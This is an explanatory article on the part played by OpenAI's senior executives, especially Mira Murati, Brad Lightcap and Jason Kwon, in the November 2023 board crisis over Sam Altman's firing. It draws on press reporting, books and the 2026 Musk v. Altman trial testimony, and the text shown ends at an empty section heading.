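# OpenAI's senior executives in the board crisis of November 2023

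## The company, the five executives and the five days

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled it dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within hours, OpenAI's executives were telling the directors to resign. By the following Wednesday, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving. Most accounts of those days focus on Altman, the directors, or Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Five senior managers, Mira Murati, Brad Lightcap, Jason Kwon, Anna Makanju and Hannah Wong, get less attention, though the directors were relying on people like them to keep the company running.

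### A nonprofit in charge of a business

Elon Musk, Altman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation with no shareholders. Its certificate of incorporation committed it to charitable and educational purposes and ruled out "the private gain of any person". OpenAI later filed the certificate with California's attorney general as part of its *Initial Registration Form* (2017).

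By 2019 the founders expected to spend billions of dollars on computing, and they wanted investors. In March of that year OpenAI (2019) announced a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a ceiling (100 times the stake, for the first round of investors), and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board of directors ("the board") controlled the subsidiary. All investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to its Charter, a published statement of its mission, came before their financial stakes. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

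Microsoft invested on those terms. By 2023 it had committed $13 billion and had no seat on the board. Confino (2023) explained during the crisis, in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, that the directors had no duty to earn investors a return and that investors could not vote the directors out. But OpenAI's products ran on Microsoft's computing power, which gave Microsoft a good deal of influence that appeared nowhere in the governance documents.

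The directors owed a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the organisation they served, which for a nonprofit includes its stated mission. At OpenAI this duty was unusually hard to define, because the Charter declared a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity while each director still had the ordinary duties of a nonprofit director. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that loyalty usually means having no conflict of interest. It saw no obvious conflict here, unless the directors had acted mainly to entrench themselves.

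Under the bylaws in the 2017 filing, the directors were also the corporation's only members, and the members elected and removed directors. They could remove any director "with or without cause", and could do so without a meeting or prior notice if enough of them signed a written consent. With six directors, four signatures were enough. A formal board meeting would have required at least forty-eight hours' notice to every director, including Altman. The members presumably amended these bylaws later, since the filing caps the board at seven and OpenAI listed eight directors in 2019. The removal clause was probably still in force in 2023, because the four directors acted as though it was.

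At the start of 2023 the board had nine members, so a majority took five votes. Then Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left, and Altman and the other remaining directors could not agree on who should replace them. With six directors, four votes were enough. Three were founders who worked at the company (Altman, Sutskever, who was chief scientist, and Greg Brockman, the president and chairman). The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever voted with the outsiders, which gave them the fourth vote.

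The board gave one reason for removing Altman in its public announcement of 17 November. After a "deliberative review process", it had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the directors in doing their job. The announcement contains no example (OpenAI, 2023). The board named Murati interim chief executive and promised a formal search for a permanent one. It also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay on as an employee, but he quit the same day.

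In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly ran a deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed risky model releases. OpenAI's staff were also waiting for a tender offer, a planned sale of existing shares, including employees' shares, that would value the company at about $86 billion.

OpenAI replaced its capped-profit arrangement in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. At the time, the Foundation held 26% of the Group and Microsoft held roughly 27%. The Foundation appoints the Group's directors and can replace them. Firing the chief executive now reportedly takes two-thirds of the Group's non-employee directors, but this needs some caution because the source, Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), is an e-commerce newsletter's summary of court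 documents. If the report is correct, the higher threshold alone would not have prevented Altman's firing in 2023, when all three non-employee directors wanted him out.

### The five executives

Murati was chief technology officer and led research, product and safety, which made her the natural stand-in. She had worked on AI products at Tesla and Leap Motion before joining OpenAI in 2018, and became chief technology officer in 2022, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Her complaints about Altman had contributed to the board's decision to fire him. She left OpenAI in September 2024 and founded Thinking Machines Lab, an AI startup.

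Lightcap, the chief operating officer, ran the business side. He had joined in 2018 as chief financial officer and, by his own account, built the first versions of the finance, legal, personnel, sales and partnerships teams (Forlini, 2026, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*). He remained chief operating officer until April 2026, then moved to special projects. On 11 August 2026, he announced that he would leave within weeks to "start something new".

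Kwon, the chief strategy officer, is a lawyer, and it showed in how he argued with the board. He had been general counsel of Y Combinator Continuity, an investment arm of the startup incubator that Altman once led, and assistant general counsel at Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI LP. He was still chief strategy officer in 2026. His Stanford Law School biography, *Jason Kwon*, says he oversees policy, legal, risk, social impact research, people and international work, though he may well have overseen fewer areas in 2023.

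Makanju was vice-president of global affairs, responsible for OpenAI's dealings with governments and regulators. She later became vice-president of global impact, and in April 2026 she moved to the OpenAI Foundation to lead its work with charities and civil society. The Foundation is the renamed nonprofit whose directors the executives confronted in 2023.

Wong ran communications. She came from Apple in 2021, built the function from nothing, and over the years handled press relations, internal messages to staff and social media, according to Axios' *OpenAI comms chief Hannah Wong to depart the company*. She left at the end of January 2026. OpenAI did not fill the post until November, when it hired Jill Hazelbaker, the president of Uber, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*.

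### 16 to 22 November 2023

The fullest early chronology is a New York Times reconstruction from December 2023, available in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. The dates below follow that chronology and are in California time.

- Thursday 16 November: Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley voted, on a video call of about fifteen minutes, to remove Altman.
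- Friday 17 November: Around noon the four told Altman by video call, then published the decision and named Murati interim chief executive. That afternoon they faced about fifteen executives, also by call.
- Saturday 18 November: D'Angelo and McCauley rang Altman and asked him to help stabilise the company. Murati joined his supporters at his house and told the board that she could no longer be interim chief executive.
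- Sunday 19 November: Talks at the office on Altman's return failed, and in the evening the board named Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, interim chief executive. Just before midnight Nadella announced that Microsoft was hiring Altman and Brockman.
- Monday 20 November: More than 700 of about 770 employees had by morning signed the employee letter, in which they said they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too.
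- Tuesday 21 November: D'Angelo and Altman agreed on Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, as a new director. By late evening there was a deal: Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat, Summers and Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, would join D'Angelo on the board, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave it.

It was already Wednesday 22 November on the east coast when the deal became public, which is why accounts give both dates.

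### What the accounts rest on

There is no official history of these days. As part of the deal, Altman accepted an independent investigation, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out. It ended in March 2024 with the finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and the firm published no report. Everything else comes from journalists, participants and, since this year, court proceedings.

The reporting of November and December 2023 drew on fresh memories. The Times spoke to more than 25 people with knowledge of the events, but most stayed anonymous, and many were presumably still fighting over whether Altman had deserved to be fired. Some of the disagreement appears in the article. Two people told the paper that Sutskever had warned directors he might quit, and his lawyer called that "categorically false". Kwon's best-known remark to the board, that it could not be the directors' duty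 to let the company die, comes from two unnamed people who knew about the meeting. Such sourcing is decent evidence for the gist of a remark but weaker evidence for its exact words.

Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* followed in 2025. Hagey and Hao had time to go back to participants and check one memory against another, so their books are more useful than the early articles for establishing the order of events and people's motives. But the books also reconstruct scenes and dialogue from recollection, and a reader often cannot tell whose. The New Yorker's investigation of April 2026 described roughly seventy pages of internal messages and documents that Sutskever and others had compiled for the board. Those pages are strong evidence of what the directors had in front of them when they voted, but they present only one side's case against Altman.

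The trial of *Musk v. Altman* involved "hundreds of pieces of evidence" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Witnesses testified under penalty of perjury, and opposing lawyers could cross-examine them. But the witnesses were describing events two and a half years old, some had a lot of money or reputation at stake, and the lawyers picked exhibits to suit a different dispute. The messages people sent during the crisis are the best evidence because their writers did not yet know who would win, so they deserve more weight than recollections from 2026 that contradict them.

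Musk's lawsuit was about OpenAI's turn to profit. He had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves by abandoning the founding mission, and accusing Microsoft of helping them. He wanted both men removed from their posts and the for-profit company dismantled, and OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had supported a for-profit arm, that his donations had no conditions, and that he was suing to hurt a competitor of his own AI company, xAI. The events of November 2023 mattered to the case because Musk's side argued that OpenAI's leaders treated the nonprofit as a "shell", and Altman's firing was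 when its directors had tried to use their power.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding the same day. The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, so they did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity, let alone whether the board had been right to fire Altman. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, as The Decoder (2026) reported.

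## The board's case and Mira Murati's part in it

The trial in Oakland revealed far more of the board's reasons than the directors had given in 2023, and many of them came from Murati. She had complained about Altman in writing more than a year before the firing, and she later supplied most of the screenshots in a memo that Sutskever wrote for the outside directors. After the firing, as interim chief executive, she worked to bring Altman back.

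### Why the directors thought they could not oversee Altman

The three outside directors depended on the chief executive for much of what they knew about OpenAI's products and safety reviews, so they could not oversee the company if they could not believe him. On this view, it hardly matters whether any single untruth was serious, because a director who catches the chief executive in several small ones has to wonder about all the statements she cannot check.

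Toner made roughly this case in her deposition. According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, she described a pattern of behaviour, including problems with "honesty and candor", and said that no single act had led to the firing. One of her examples was the release of ChatGPT, which she learned about from screenshots on Twitter. It did not surprise her, because by then she was used to the board hearing little. She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee him. Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the whole board had been extremely concerned about the launch, but Musk's lawyers represented her at the trial, so she is hardly a neutral witness.

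Hagey reported a longer list of complaints in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025. The blogger Zvi summarised it in *OpenAI #12*, though he thinks the firing was justified, so his emphasis needs some caution. Altman claimed that the deployment safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors. He also did not tell them that he owned OpenAI's startup investment fund, an arrangement he described as temporary and made for tax reasons. He told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board because of an article Toner had written, but McCauley had not said that.

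The story about McCauley is probably the most damaging of these, because it concerned who would sit on the board and the directors could check it by talking to one another. Toner could also check the safety approvals, so the charge that Altman misled the board did not rest entirely on Murati's word. But Sutskever's own part in the McCauley episode is a little awkward. He testified that he had thought Toner's article, which praised Anthropic, a rival company, was close to "obviously inappropriate", and that he had at one point supported removing her.

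Murati gave the board evidence from inside the company. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reported Toner's testimony that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. One of Murati's complaints bore directly on oversight. In Hagey's account, Altman responded to her criticism by bringing the head of personnel to their one-to-one meetings, until Murati said she would not share her feedback with the board. If that is right, Altman was closing off one of the few ways the directors had of learning about the company without him. But a head of personnel can also sit in on tense meetings for ordinary reasons. Sutskever described the episode in his memo as "subtle retaliation" without speaking to Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between Altman and Murati.

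### Murati's complaints and Sutskever's memo

Murati had put her complaints about Altman's management in writing more than a year before the crisis, in a document dated 30 September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. She apparently gave it to Altman himself. She wrote that constant panic about projects and people was producing "chaos and churn", and that OpenAI talked about focus while trying to do everything fast. She complained that Altman would tell her a team was failing while also saying he did not know what was going on. The company's top goal was $100 million in revenue, and by her account Altman did not care how it got there. She asked him to bring his worries to her directly, to use official channels when he wanted changes, and to set up in-depth reviews when he was unsure how things stood.

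In the document, Murati writes as a senior manager asking her boss to stop going around her. She wanted Altman to run the company better and was not asking him to leave, and nothing that Field quotes from the document accuses him of lying. It is still useful evidence because of its date. Murati held these views, and told Altman so, long before the directors had the votes to remove him, so it is hard to argue that she invented them to take his job.

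Accounts differ on how her complaints reached the directors. Isaac (2024), a New York Times reporter, wrote that Murati had approached the board with concerns about Altman's leadership in the weeks before the firing. Murati told The New Yorker in 2026 that the board had sought feedback and that she had accurately shared what she was seeing. Toner said it started when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns. These accounts may describe different conversations, but the difference matters to Murati because answering a director's questions looks much less like plotting than going to the board uninvited.

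Sutskever wanted the board to fire Altman, and he set out the case in a memo. In his October 2025 deposition, he said that D'Angelo had most likely asked him for screenshots, and that "most or all" of those he used came from Murati. On the memo's first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. He sent the memo to the three outside directors as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

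Sutskever's memo about Altman ran to 52 pages, and he also wrote one about Brockman. The New Yorker, which described several memos, gave a figure of about seventy pages. That figure probably covers both memos, although no source states this explicitly.

The memo also drew on Lightcap, perhaps without his knowledge. In it, Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had learned it in a conversation with Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Altman denies that Y Combinator fired him, and its co-founder Paul Graham has said publicly that he only wanted Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI. Sutskever also repeated, without checking, Murati's claim that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said that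 it had not occurred to him and that he had "fully believed" Murati.

A board that distrusts its chief executive has to find other sources, but Sutskever relied on just one for a large part of the case he gave the other directors, which is a serious weakness. He had suggested in the memo that they talk to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether anyone had done so. Looking back, he called the process "rushed" and the board inexperienced, and said that secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation. His regret should be discounted somewhat, because he still held a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. His account of whom he had not called is easier to believe, because it is specific and reflects badly on him.

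Sutskever also had his own quarrel with Altman. Hagey reported that Altman had promised both Sutskever and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct OpenAI's research, and that Sutskever then began looking for a way to replace Altman. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman.

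### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

One allegation in the memo involves two of the five executives, and Murati later testified about it. It concerns whether GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023, had to go through the company's deployment safety board before release.

Altman told Murati that the legal department had decided the model did not need the review. Murati then asked Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure that the model went through the review. She also sent screenshots of the matter to Sutskever, who put them in the memo under a heading about Altman lying to her about Kwon's opinion. At the 2026 trial,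 the jury watched a recording in which a lawyer asked Murati whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered "No."

Murati is a good witness to what Altman and Kwon each told her, but she cannot know everything that passed between them. Altman might have misheard Kwon, or turned a loose remark into a legal opinion because it was convenient. The directors would have needed to hear from Kwon to rule that out, and Sutskever never spoke to him. By 2025 Sutskever also conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it, though in 2023 he had thought he knew.

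If Murati's testimony is right, no model escaped review. Zvi's summary implies that OpenAI skipped the review, but Murati testified that she arranged it, and her sworn account deserves more weight. Zvi fairly points out, in the board's favour, that skipping the review might have been defensible, but misreporting a lawyer's opinion in order to skip it would not be. The episode was serious for the directors even without any danger from the model, because the deployment safety board was one of their few protections against a reckless release. It had worked here only because Murati did not take Altman's word.

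Altman's replies have addressed the general accusation. When The Verge asked him why the board had lost trust in him, he said that would be "a better question for them". He told The New Yorker that he had avoided conflict too much, especially early in his career. That is close to how Murati described him, and it would explain a habit of telling people what they wanted to hear, but not why he would attribute a decision to lawyers who had not made it.

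### The source as interim chief executive

On 16 November the four directors signed one document that dismissed Altman and named Murati in his place. They had reason to think the choice would work, both because of her position in the company and because they knew what she thought of Altman. Hagey reported that they were counting on her support. They presumably also expected a familiar manager to keep the staff calm. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

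But the same plan made it hard for the directors to explain themselves. Much of their evidence consisted of Murati's messages, and publishing it would have shown Altman and the whole staff that the new chief executive had helped to remove her predecessor. So when the executives demanded reasons on Friday, the directors gave no details that could have revealed her role.

Protecting Murati as a source explains only part of the directors' silence. They could have left her out and still described the launch of ChatGPT, the startup fund and the safety approvals that Toner had checked. The New Yorker reported that they were following legal advice when they published so little. Zvi also objects that protecting Murati was no reason to keep the explanation from her. According to his summary of Hagey's report, the directors asked her to take over without telling her why they had fired Altman. She had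 supplied the screenshots and may have guessed a good deal, but it was a strange way to treat someone whose support the plan required.

Microsoft learned of the decision only moments before the announcement. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from directors about their reasons, and he called the affair "amateur city", according to Courthouse News. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces an email that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent colleagues on Sunday morning with his best understanding of the events. Scott began by writing that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman.

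### What Murati did over the weekend

Murati was in touch with Nadella from the day of the firing, and she wrote most of the messages in their exchange. By Sunday, the day after she told the board she could not stay in the post, she had rehired Altman, or at least told Nadella that she had. When he asked whether D'Angelo knew, she said yes. An interim chief executive can presumably hire people, but only the board could make Altman chief executive again. Still, the move showed the directors that the person they had put in charge was working against their decision.

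That Sunday the board defended the firing in a statement and repeated that Altman's lack of transparency had prevented it from supervising the company. Apparently referring to this statement, Murati texted Nadella that she was "not putting my name on this", or words very close to that.

Murati and Altman exchanged 78 texts over fourteen hours on 19 and 20 November. Altman told her that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree to an arrangement that Altman and Nadella had rejected, and that they needed to start on "plan b". Later he asked whether things were going in a good or a bad direction, since Nadella and others were anxious. "Directionally very bad," Murati replied. "Sam this is very bad." Fortune (2026) noted that this reply became a popular internet joke during the trial. Altman asked to join the meeting, but Murati told him the directors did not want him there. When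 he offered to walk away if that would help, she answered that they were convinced he had to go and had taken her through all their reasons he could not be chief executive.

Altman was baffled because the directors had been telling him all weekend that they wanted him back. Murati said they wanted a new chief executive in place that night and that it would not be her. She called Shear the "rando twitch guy" and hoped that Nadella could help undo the decision.

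Field dates the "very bad" message to about 2:30 on Monday morning. The times are probably in UTC, which would put the message at about 6:30 on Sunday evening in California, while the board was still settling on Shear. It can hardly have been sent at 2:30 California time, because Altman is still asking in these texts who the new chief executive will be. The board had named Shear on Sunday evening, and by midnight Microsoft had announced that it was hiring Altman.

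Murati was telling Altman what the directors were saying during their last deliberations about her successor. On Monday, after they had replaced her, she asked Nadella for a public statement supporting the OpenAI team. She was afraid of losing researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis's Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI. She also signed the employee letter.

### Toner's account and Murati's

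In her testimony, Toner sharply criticised Murati's conduct after the firing, calling her "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive". She said Murati had seemed uninterested in telling her own team that her conversations with directors had been a significant factor in the decision. Toner also said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, without realising that "she was the wind". By Toner's account, Murati wanted the board to make the decision look legitimate before she would serve, and did not grasp that her own support could have done that.

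Murati stood by her criticism of Altman. She testified that it was "completely management related" and that she had been asking him to lead clearly and not undermine her. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* quotes her concern that he told one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite". Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* reports that she said the issue was the chaos he created, not safety. She still wanted him back, because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and the board had not followed a process that people could trust. Robertson and colleagues also report that she said the old problems continued after he returned.

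Her complaints and her support for Altman's return fit both accounts. A manager can think her boss deceptive and still prefer him to the collapse of the company. The GPT-4 Turbo episode also fits both, although it looks at first like a safety complaint. For Murati, it was another time when she could not rely on Altman's word and had to do extra work. The directors, who could not simply go and ask Kwon, had more reason to treat the same behaviour as grounds for dismissal.

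"Passive" is a poor description of Murati's conduct in the messages from the time. She rehired Altman, kept him informed and pressed Nadella to intervene, and was passive only about defending the board. Toner's remark about the wind makes her sound slower to choose than she was. By Saturday she had told the board that she could not continue, before Microsoft's job offer and before most of the staff had signed anything. Her complaint about the process has support from Sutskever, who had voted for the firing.

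Her silence about her own role fits Toner's account better. Fear for the company explains why she wanted Altman back, but not why she let colleagues believe that the board had acted for no reason. Her text to Altman about the directors' reasons also reads as though she had no part in making the case against him. She may have been frightened. The New Yorker cites a person with knowledge of a conversation in which Altman told her that his allies were "finding bad things" to damage her reputation. Altman does not recall it. If it happened, it would make her silence easier to understand and support what she had told the board about him.

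It is uncertain whether Murati's open support would have saved the board's decision. Toner assumes that employees would have listened to her, but many had their own reasons for wanting Altman back. It is also unclear how much Murati understood about how her evidence would be used. Sutskever thought it "possible and likely" that he had shown her the finished memo, but he did not definitely remember doing so. If she did read it, she knew before the vote that her screenshots were being used to accuse Altman of lying, and her description of the matter as a management problem becomes harder to accept.

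## The executives' case: explain the firing or resign

According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever showed his memo to nobody at OpenAI outside the board except, probably, Murati. The other executives therefore knew little more than the public about why Altman was fired when they learned of it. They had to reassure staff, customers and Microsoft about a decision they could not explain.

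The executives had a strong case against the board. The directors could pursue their mission only through the company, and the company consisted largely of researchers who could find other jobs within days. If the directors could not explain the firing, for legal or other reasons, they could not hold OpenAI together and should resign in favor of people who could. This argument did not depend on Altman's honesty, since an executive could believe that he had lied and still think the board was now doing more damage than he was.

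By Saturday morning customers were already considering other suppliers and Google was trying to hire OpenAI's best people, according to the New York Times reconstruction in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Foley & Lardner noted that the firing also derailed the tender offer. The executives presumably had their own shares to think about, but they could still have been right about the danger to the company.

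### The Friday meeting

On the afternoon of 17 November, about fifteen executives met at OpenAI's office, and the directors joined by call. The directors said that Altman had lied to the board but that they could not elaborate for legal reasons. One employee shouted, "This is a coup." Kwon accused the directors of violating their fiduciary duties by letting the company die, and Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. The executives said they would all leave unless the directors resigned that night.

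The directors' legal advice concerned public statements and so did not cover a closed meeting with fifteen senior managers, although anything the directors said there might well have leaked. The directors were also protecting Murati as a source. She was by then "leading her colleagues in a revolt against the board", according to a passage from Hagey's book quoted in *More details of when Sam Altman was fired by the OpenAI board* (Manton, 2025).

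Hagey's account has a different deadline. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives told the directors at one meeting to explain the firing or resign within thirty minutes, or the executive team would quit. The summary does not date the meeting, which may have been Friday's or a later confrontation. If it was Friday's, the executives may have first demanded an answer within thirty minutes and then settled on "that night".

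The two versions also differ on what the executives wanted. In the Times version they demanded resignations, while in Hagey's an explanation would have been enough. Hagey's version makes the executives look more reasonable, but the board probably had less of a choice between explaining and resigning than it suggests, because four directors could hardly have agreed with their lawyers in half an hour on what to disclose.

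The Verge reported another deadline of 5 p.m. on Saturday, after which many staff would supposedly resign. The Times reported an ultimatum from Altman and his allies that expired at 10 a.m. on Sunday, and Bloomberg reported another deadline at 5 p.m. that day. The directors let all of them pass. Brockman and a few researchers had quit on Friday, but Murati, Lightcap, Kwon, Makanju and Wong stayed, so by Sunday evening the directors had some reason to doubt that the executives would carry out their threat.

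### Toner's reply

Toner's remark about destroying the company was the executives' best evidence that the board did not care whether OpenAI survived, but accounts of its wording differ. The Times reported that Toner said on Friday that destroying the company "could be" consistent with the mission. The employee letter used "would be". Sutskever remembered the executives saying that OpenAI could not survive unless Altman returned, and that this was inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it was consistent, and Sutskever thought she had put it "even more directly than that". He did not say which day this was. He may have been describing Friday's exchange with the emphasis on Altman's return, or Toner may have made the point more than once.

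"Could be" is hard to dispute, because the board of a nonprofit founded to make sure that AI benefits everyone has to be able to imagine circumstances in which it should close the nonprofit's own company. Sutskever accepted this for "hypothetical extreme circumstances", but said that in November 2023 his answer was definitely no. "Would be" is far more alarming, because it suggests that the directors had already decided that OpenAI was expendable.

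The directors' conduct fits the milder version better. On Saturday morning D'Angelo and McCauley were asking Altman to help stabilise the company, and on Tuesday the board gave way. Marcus argues in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the directors preferred to preserve the company, because they were willing to step down once nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. That's fair, but a concession on Tuesday is only indirect evidence of what Toner meant on Friday. Even the milder version was a terrible thing to tell managers who were trying to stop their teams from leaving.

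The directors also looked for a way to keep OpenAI going without Altman. Sutskever testified that over the weekend they discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other first. He joined a call with Anthropic's leaders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and recalled that Toner was the most supportive director. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, which is a reason for some caution about his impression of Toner's enthusiasm. If his account is right, the directors were trying to save the organisation through a merger that many of the executives would probably have regarded as its end.

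### Whether the directors were breaking the law

Kwon's practical argument was better than his legal one. Foley & Lardner explains that Delaware's duty of care requires directors to inform themselves reasonably about the material facts before they decide. Both this duty and the duty of loyalty apply to directors of nonprofits. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a Delaware court held that the standards for nonprofit directors come from business case law.

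That helps Kwon's case a little, because OpenAI's unusual mission did not exempt the directors from the ordinary duties. Foley & Lardner also doubted that the law let the directors pursue the interests of "all of humanity" to the exclusion of those of investors and employees. But the investors and employees had agreed in writing that the Charter came before their returns, so they had weak grounds to complain that the board had failed to protect the value of their shares.

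The word "company" is also ambiguous. The directors owed their loyalty to the nonprofit, and the part falling apart was mainly the business it controlled. The nonprofit could have formally survived the loss of that business, but with very little left for pursuing its mission. So the directors needed a good reason to put the business at risk, though doing so was not automatically a breach of their duty.

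The executives had better grounds for complaint under the duty of care. Foley & Lardner question whether the directors had properly considered the relevant facts, citing the surprise firing, Brockman's exclusion from the discussions, the few minutes' notice to Microsoft and the board's apparent disregard for the tender offer. Sutskever's failure to check his allegations with the people he named adds to those doubts. But even if the directors had decided carelessly, the law would not necessarily have required them to resign.

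In Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, Toner said that a lawyer for OpenAI, whom she did not name, tried to claim that it would be illegal for the directors not to resign immediately, because they would be in breach of their duties if the company fell apart. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reported that Toner called this an "intimidation tactic".

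It is easy to see why she took it that way, since the lawyer was telling unpaid directors that they were acting unlawfully and the only remedy he offered was the one the executives wanted. He may have believed what he said, and a lawyer who thinks directors are about to breach their duties ought to warn them. But his conclusion was far too strong, because directors who leave in the middle of a crisis are not obviously taking better care of the organisation than directors who stay and negotiate. Toner answered that OpenAI was a very unusual organisation whose mission came first. That explains why she felt free to refuse, but it does not answer the complaint about care.

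### Lightcap's memo and the WilmerHale review

On Saturday morning, Lightcap sent staff a memo about the firing, which had taken "us all by surprise". He wrote that the executives had spoken to the board several times and could say "definitively" that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in OpenAI's financial, business, safety, security or privacy practices. He called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Tong quoted the memo at length for Reuters in *OpenAI CEO's ouster was over "breakdown of communications," not "malfeasance"*. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) includes a further passage, in which Lightcap wrote that staff must be feeling "confusion, sadness, and perhaps some fear" and that the executives were working towards a resolution.

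Employees and customers had spent a night wondering whether there was fraud or a dangerous model at OpenAI, and Lightcap wanted to end the speculation. His wording also made it easier for Altman to return, since a chief executive can recover from poor communication much more easily than from dishonesty.

Lightcap was definite that the firing was not over malfeasance, even though the directors were refusing to explain it. Most likely, the directors were willing to rule things out. When Nadella asked D'Angelo on Friday whether Altman had done anything nefarious, D'Angelo said "No" and otherwise spoke in generalities. The executives probably got similar answers, which would have let Lightcap deny malfeasance without knowing what had gone wrong.

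The WilmerHale review later backed the denial. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, finances, or statements to investors, customers or business partners, a list close to Lightcap's own. Toner also said that safety was not the reason.

Lightcap's "breakdown in communication" holds up much less well. The directors had told the executives on Friday that Altman had lied, and Lightcap recast that accusation as a misunderstanding between Altman and the board. On Sunday the board repeated that the problem was Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency". WilmerHale described a breakdown in trust, and it found that the board's original announcement, which said Altman had not been consistently candid, "accurately recounted" the directors' reasons. That finding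 leaves open whether their charge was true.

The denial in Lightcap's memo could also mislead employees into thinking that safety reviews played no part in the dispute. Several of the statements that the directors distrusted were about safety approvals, although the board did not fire Altman over a belief that a product was dangerous.

WilmerHale had far better access than any journalist. The firm began work in December 2023, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including one with Sutskever. But the public has only a summary from a special committee of the new board. Taylor and Summers, who hired the firm, had become directors under the deal that restored Altman. The safest findings to rely on are those that did not suit the new board or that other sources support.

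WilmerHale's review largely vindicated the executives on the process. The firm found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. Sutskever himself called the process "rushed", which supports this finding. The firm also found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company, which is believable but a weak defence.

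The review gave little support to Kwon's position on the law. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) reports that Taylor, by then the chairman, told reporters the review had concluded that the old board acted in good faith. This deserves some weight, because the new directors had no obvious reason to flatter their predecessors. The new board returned Altman to his seat, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which gave staff a safer way to complain than passing screenshots through a colleague.

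### Kwon's memo and Sunday's talks

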